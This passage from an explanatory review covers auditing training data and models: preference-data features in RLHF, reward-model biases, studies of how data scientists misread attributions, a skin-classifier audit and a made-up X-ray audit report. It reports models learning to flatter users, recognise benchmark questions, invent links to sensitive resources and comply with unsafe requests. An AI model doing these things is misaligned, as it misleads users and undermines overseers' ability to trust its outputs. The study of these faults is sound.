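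The sustainability result is correct but easy to misread as a dislike of environmentalism among the annotators, 75% of whom described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. A reward model might still learn to penalize it everywhere, including where it is relevant.

### How far to trust the descriptions

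The features miss much of what drives people's choices. On the five main datasets, they predicted those choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the full text. The gap was small on LMArena (0.700 against 0.716) but large on HH-RLHF (0.587 against 0.789), so the features don't capture most of what drives the choices in HH-RLHF.

Several checks suggest that the features are real. Some Community Alignment annotators had explained their choices in writing, and 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. The 33.3% match rate also shows that the language model judging the matches was fairly lenient. Three outside researchers rated 47 of the most predictive features and found all of them interpretable and 41 helpful. Repeating the analysis on HH-RLHF with a different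 random seed, or with a different model to produce the initial numbers, gave similar features.

In the strongest check, Movva and colleagues changed the training data. A reward model trained on the original LMArena data picked the safe answer in only 8.9% of cases on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. They then swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 1,000 examples where the anti-refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the altered data scored 46.2%, with no loss on other tests. Swapping removes the bad signal and also adds the opposite one, so deleting the same examples would probably have helped less. The result still shows that the method found examples that affect the safety score.

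None of this establishes why people chose as they did. Their reasons may not matter for predicting what a model will learn, because a model can learn any feature that correlates with the choices.

### Comparing the prediction with the trained model

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tested such predictions by training a model and looking at what changed. They used Dolci, a widely used open dataset of preferences, and took their features from inside the language model itself, Llama-3.1-8B. Their method can also take the prompt into account, which Movva and colleagues leave out. This matters for a behaviour such as refusing, which is appropriate when someone asks for help with a crime but not when they ask for ordinary advice. For each type of prompt, they compare how strongly the chosen answers favour a feature with how strongly chosen answers favour it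 in the rest of the data.

For features of the answers in general, the predicted changes matched the actual ones closely ($R^2 = 0.9$). For behaviours tied to a particular kind of prompt, the match was weaker ($R^2 = 0.58$), partly because some of these prompts make up only about 0.1% of the data. The same features produced both the predictions and the measurements, and the test prompts came from Dolci, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the method predicts behaviours that the features can't represent or behaviour on other kinds of prompts.

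A separate test doesn't have that weakness. The features indicated that Dolci rewards complying with unsafe requests, and the model did become more compliant on standard safety benchmarks after training. Three other models, from two families and with up to 70 billion parameters, also became more compliant, which suggests that the data caused the change.

To counter an unwanted feature, the researchers subtracted its score from the reward during training:

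$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y),$$

where $s$ measures how strongly answer $y$ shows the feature and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. This was the most consistent way to restore refusals of harmful requests without adding refusals of harmless ones. Rarer behaviours were harder to fix. Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop the model from flattering users who proposed physics theories, writing objectionable fan fiction, recognising benchmark questions and inventing links to sensitive resources. Only the drop in invented links was statistically reliable.

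The fan fiction is another example of inherited behaviour. Training still made the behaviour more common after the researchers filtered the relevant examples out of the preference data. They then found many more similar examples in the data from an earlier training stage. They suggest that other preference examples amplified a tendency the model already had, which an audit of the preference data alone would have missed.

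### What reward models inherit

Reward models can be audited directly, and recent audits keep finding the same faults. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found persistent biases involving length, flattery and overconfidence, and sensitivity to the order of the answers and to the style of particular chatbots. *RewardExplainer* (2026) proposes explanations for a reward model's scores and filters them using edited answers. From 50 pairs of answers, it identified six suspect preferences in one model, including those for redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language.

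A single preference pair often can't show which property of the chosen answer led to the reward. As *BiasReducer* (2026) points out, the chosen answer may be both longer and more confident than the rejected one. *SteerRM* (2026) avoids this problem for formatting by producing versions of an answer that differ only in surface format or style. It then finds the reward model's internal features that respond to the difference and suppresses them, without retraining the model.

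Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and some of the reward model's preferences come from that language model rather than from the preference data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. They had each reward model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to a question asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, and to 53 variations of that question. Models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively high, while those built on Gemma did the same for words about relationships, such as "love". In one pair from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the highest-scoring answer was "Freedom" for the Llama version and "Love" for the Gemma version.

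The underlying language models differed in the same way before reward-model training. Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models on identical data and found the difference surprisingly durable. One-word answers are an unusual test, and Movva and colleagues question how far the results of an earlier study of this kind apply to realistic prompts. An auditor could test this by training reward models from two different language models on the same preference data and comparing their scores for ordinary pairs of answers.

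## How should findings be reported to collaborators and decision-makers?

The people who can act on an audit finding usually didn't carry out the audit. Showing them attributions may not help, because even data scientists often misread attributions. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted, from 1994 US census data, whether someone earned more than $50,000. The researchers had planted flaws in the data, such as changing the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, to imitate a common way of filling in missing values. Each participant used either SHAP or a transparent model of the kind that Caruana and colleagues built for pneumonia, then answered questions about the affected features.

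The researchers planted four flaws, which gave the 11 participants 44 chances to raise a concern. Participants did so 11 times, even though the researchers counted any mention of confusion or suspicion. One flaw, a change to the age data, made the predictions spike at 38, but only four participants questioned this. One said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one participant noticed that three job categories were different names for the same thing. On average, participants rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

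In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw plots with rearranged feature names, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These respondents were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did. Overall, 18.3% of respondents gave the model a low rating for readiness and 14.2% were neutral, so about two thirds leaned towards deploying it. (They had no stake in the model and couldn't explore the data themselves, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work.)

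Novices can trust attribution plots too much, while experts can blame the attribution method for problems in the data or model. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP on a dataset of Titanic passengers. The novices tended to treat the SHAP plots as the truth. Several experts noticed odd results that came from the data or the model but blamed SHAP for them, and only two correctly separated the problems. The novices answered 80.9% of the test questions correctly and the experts 74.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

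Readers who trust an attribution map may accept a shortcut because the map seems to explain it, while sceptical readers may dismiss a real flaw along with the map. A report that leads with an intervention test and a count from the data avoids both problems, since these don't depend on the attribution method.

Many of the people who make decisions about a model never see attributions. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019). Attributions were the most common type of explanation, but their main readers were engineers and data scientists, who mostly used them to check models before deployment. Of the eight deployments the paper lists, five provided explanations to engineers and three to loan officers, insurance risk analysts or content moderators.

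Bhatt and colleagues also found that organisations tended to treat experts' judgement as the standard for a good explanation. This is risky in an audit because attributions can look sensible to an expert even when the model is predicting the wrong target. The attributions of the algorithm that predicted medical cost in place of health, for example, would probably have looked sensible to a doctor. Asking experts what a feature means and whether it should affect the decision is more useful than asking them whether an attribution map looks right.

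### Translating model evidence into clinical terms

An audit of skin-cancer classifiers shows one way to do this. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) examined two smartphone apps, two academic classifiers and a classifier modelled on the winner of a melanoma competition. DeGrave, who also led the COVID-19 audit, worked with dermatologists on the study. The journal version appeared that December as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

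For each classifier, the researchers trained image generators to redraw a picture of a skin lesion in two ways, so that the classifier called one version benign and the other malignant. Both versions had to look realistic and stay close to the original. The researchers compared the two versions because comparing either one with the original would also pick up any changes the generator makes to every image. They also modified an existing training method so that it no longer encouraged changes that didn't affect the classifier's output.

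Two dermatologists then examined the pairs without knowing which classifier was involved or which version it had called malignant. They chose the version that looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words. After each had judged 100 pairs, the team grouped these descriptions into a standard list, which the dermatologists could still add to. The audit used 192 original images, or 960 pairs across the five classifiers. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so judging all 960 would take each dermatologist about 24 hours.

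Darker pigmentation in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, and it nearly always went with a malignant prediction, as a dermatologist would expect. But the classifiers also responded to the texture, hair and pinkness of the skin around the lesion. Pinker images got more benign predictions from one academic classifier and more malignant predictions from one of the apps.

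To check the result for pinkness, the researchers shifted the colours of 20,260 images by a fixed amount in many directions, so that the other colours served as a comparison for pink. The predictions rose or fell as the image pairs had suggested. The largest average change was a drop of 0.17 in one classifier's output, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers tested only pinkness this way because they could not reliably edit most of the other attributes separately.

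Pinkness, like a scanner's contrast setting, can affect the whole image, so an attribution map would probably have missed it. Su-In Lee, a leader of the project, says in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* that such maps are poorly suited to skin images, where the relevant features overlap and differ in texture and tone. The dermatologists' descriptions also made the finding easier to act on. "Pinker background skin" suggests a difference in lighting or camera colour balance, which clinics can standardise and data collectors can deliberately vary.

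Some of the descriptions had more than one possible cause. The versions that the classifiers called malignant often had darker background skin, which could reflect skin tone, lighting or camera settings. DeGrave and colleagues couldn't separate these causes, so they treated all three as possible. A report should also list every cause that remains possible, because the remedies differ. Developers need more images of dark skin if the cause is skin tone, but more varied lighting if the cause is lighting.

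An audit of the model also can't show how it came to use a cue. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, a dermatologist who co-authored the audit, suggests that a training set might have contained many melanomas on hairy skin, which could explain why a classifier would associate hair with melanoma. But on images taken through a dermatologist's magnifying instrument, the audited classifiers typically associated hair with benign lesions. Counting the hairy images for each diagnosis in the training data would test whether the data could explain either association.

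### A report on a laterality marker

The COVID-19 audit showed that swapping a laterality marker could greatly change a prediction, but it tested only a few images. Suppose an auditor tests a pneumonia classifier on many more images, and the attribution maps highlight a boxed "R" that some X-ray machines print instead of a plain one. The table is a short report of the results, with made-up numbers.

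| Part of the report | What it says |
|---|---|
| Claim | The classifier treats a boxed "R" as evidence of pneumonia. |
| Share of data affected | In the training data, 1,200 of 2,000 positive X-rays (60%) and 900 of 18,000 negative X-rays (5%) have a boxed "R". |
| Intervention on negatives | We took 500 random negative X-rays that have a plain "R" and that the classifier had cleared. After we swapped in a boxed "R", it flagged 90 of them (18%). |
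| Control | When we swapped in a plain "R" from another X-ray instead, it flagged 10 of the same 500 (2%). |
| Intervention on positives | We took 300 positive X-rays that have a boxed "R" and that the classifier had flagged. With a plain "R", it missed 45 (15%). With another boxed "R", it missed 6 (2%). |
| Rival explanations | The swap itself could disturb the classifier, but the controls suggest that this accounts for only about 2%. The boxed "R" may be common among positives because one hospital uses it, or because bedside machines print it and sicker patients need bedside X-rays. |
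| Still unknown | We don't know which of these explains the link in the data, or whether the classifier would switch to another cue if we removed the marker. |
| Decision requested | Stop using the classifier to prioritise patients until a retrained version passes the same tests. Pay for 1,000 new test X-rays, with positives and negatives from the same machines. |

The boxed "R" marker adds about 16 percentage points to the false alarm rate, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12 to 20 points. The attribution maps can go in an appendix to explain why the marker was tested.

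The rival explanations in the table address two separate questions. The controls help establish that the classifier reacts to the boxed "R" itself, but they don't explain why the marker is more common among positives. That explanation affects what the hospital should collect. If bedside machines print the boxed "R", the new negatives should include patients who had bedside X-rays for other reasons.

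Different readers need different parts of this report. The data collector needs a clear description of the boxed "R" and a request for more negative X-rays with it and more positive ones without it, since both are scarce. The request should also cover each X-ray's machine, hospital and patient position, so that the next audit can separate their effects. The collector may already know the answer to an open question, such as when a hospital changed its machines.

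A clinician needs to know what kinds of error to expect. Among X-rays that the classifier would otherwise clear, a boxed "R" causes about 16 extra false alarms per 100. The tests on positives suggest that about 13 of every 100 correct alerts on X-rays with the boxed "R" depend on it, so the classifier may miss more cases at a hospital that uses a plain "R". The clinician can also say whether patients who get bedside X-rays are sicker, and whether the classifier should take that into account.

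A manager needs to know the consequences and the options. Suppose a hospital takes 100 chest X-rays a day and the classifier currently clears 90 of them. If the hospital switched every machine from the plain "R" to the boxed one, it could expect about 14 extra false alarms a day. The report should state who needs to decide, by when, and what test result would allow the classifier back into use. Many of the data scientists Kaur and colleagues surveyed judged a model's readiness by intuition, and an agreed pass mark leaves less room for that.

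### Choosing a remedy

The remedy depends on why the model makes the mistake. If a model that predicted the label perfectly would still lead to bad decisions, as when the label is medical cost, the label has to change. If the label is right but the data contain too few examples that contradict the shortcut, collecting more of them is the most direct solution.

Changing the model makes more sense when the data already contain enough exceptions, or when the cue comes from a pretrained model that the developer can replace. Restricting use is the quickest way to prevent harm, and sometimes the only safe option. For example, nobody could ethically collect the missing examples of pneumonia patients with asthma, because that would mean sending those patients home.

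The made-up report shows how much the costs can differ. For the boxed "R" to carry no information about pneumonia, it would have to be equally common among positives and negatives. If the hospital collected $x$ more negative X-rays with the boxed "R" and changed nothing else, it would need

$$\frac{900+x}{18{,}000+x}=0.6,$$

which gives $x = 24{,}750$. That is more than the whole existing dataset.

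The developers could instead give more weight to the 900 negative X-rays that already have the boxed "R". Each would have to count 28.5 times as much as a negative X-ray without it. This needs no new images, but 5% of the negatives would then carry 60% of the negatives' total weight, so any other oddity in those 900 could become a new shortcut. Covering every marker also needs no new images, but other differences between the machines might remain. The sensible first step is probably to reweight the data or cover the markers, and to spend the collection budget on a test set that can show whether this worked.

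A repair can also raise the test score without solving the problem. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, Pfeuffer, Baum and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to sort chest X-rays into normal, COVID-19 and other viral pneumonia. It was 91.06% accurate on held-out images, but an attribution map highlighted the "R" on a COVID-19 X-ray. The team took this as a sign of a shortcut, though they did not report editing the image to test it. They hired crowdworkers to outline the throat, lungs and torso in nearly 3,000 X-rays, then retrained the classifier with a penalty for relying on anything outside the outlines. Accuracy rose to 94.50%.

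A manager who saw only the higher accuracy might well have approved the classifier. But the researchers reviewed the new maps with four radiologists and lung specialists, who wondered why some maps highlighted the shoulders. Shoulder bones look different in children because their skeletons are still growing. When the team checked the sources, they found that all the normal and viral pneumonia X-rays were of children, while most of the COVID-19 X-rays were of adults. The penalty couldn't remove this cue, because children and adults also differ inside the outlined areas.

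They then tried two other remedies, first narrowing the task to recognising viral pneumonia in children. This removed the age difference between the classes but excluded COVID-19. Accuracy was 93.91%, though Pfeuffer and colleagues warn that X-rays of the same patient may have been in both the training and the test data.

The second was to replace the children's X-rays with normal and pneumonia X-rays from the NIH. Accuracy fell to 67.23%. Some of that drop may have other causes, since the new dataset was less than half the size and the researchers trained this classifier without the penalty. Even so, the lower figure is probably closer to what the classifier could do without the age cue.

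The new dataset still had a serious flaw. All the COVID-19 X-rays came from the original collection and all the others from the NIH, so a classifier could recognise COVID-19 by its source, as in the earlier COVID-19 audit. When the team tested the classifier on COVID-19 X-rays from Hannover Medical School, it distinguished them poorly from other pneumonia. A source shortcut would cause this, but the two diseases may also look alike. The team stopped there and planned to collect more data, this time with information about the patients. Counting the labels by source would have exposed both flaws earlier.

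After any remedy, the auditor should repeat the intervention test on new images. The experiment with coloured patches and skin lesions showed that attribution maps alone can make an incomplete repair look successful.

### Recording the finding

The original dataset in that study had won an award on Kaggle, a data science competition website, and Pfeuffer and colleagues found that many papers had used it without addressing the age difference. One line in the dataset's documentation could have warned researchers about it. A datasheet accompanies a dataset and describes who collected the data, how, from whom and for what purpose. A model card describes a trained model's intended uses, its test results for different groups and its known limitations.

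An auditor should record a finding in both the datasheet and the model card, because different people read them. For the boxed "R" marker on the X-rays, the datasheet would give the number of X-rays with each marker, broken down by label and machine. The model card would give the results of the swap tests and say where hospitals shouldn't use the classifier. Someone who reuses the X-rays to train a different model may never see the first model's card.

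In the European Union, some of this work will become a legal duty. Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, to examine their data for harmful biases. They must also identify gaps or shortcomings in the data that prevent compliance with the Act, and work out how to address them. The article also covers assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, so it is relevant to proxy labels as well as missing examples. It doesn't prescribe attributions or any other method.

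These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, and the amendments have been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under certain EU product laws. Medical devices are in the later group, according to itcko's *EU AI Omnibus*, a summary written before the final vote. The new dates are 16 months and a year later than the original ones, respectively.

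Some audits need sensitive personal data, for example to check whether a skin-cancer classifier makes more mistakes for patients of one ethnic group. The European Union now allows developers of AI systems and organisations that use them to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary and with safeguards. This permission takes effect before the Article 10 duties so that developers can look for problems in advance.
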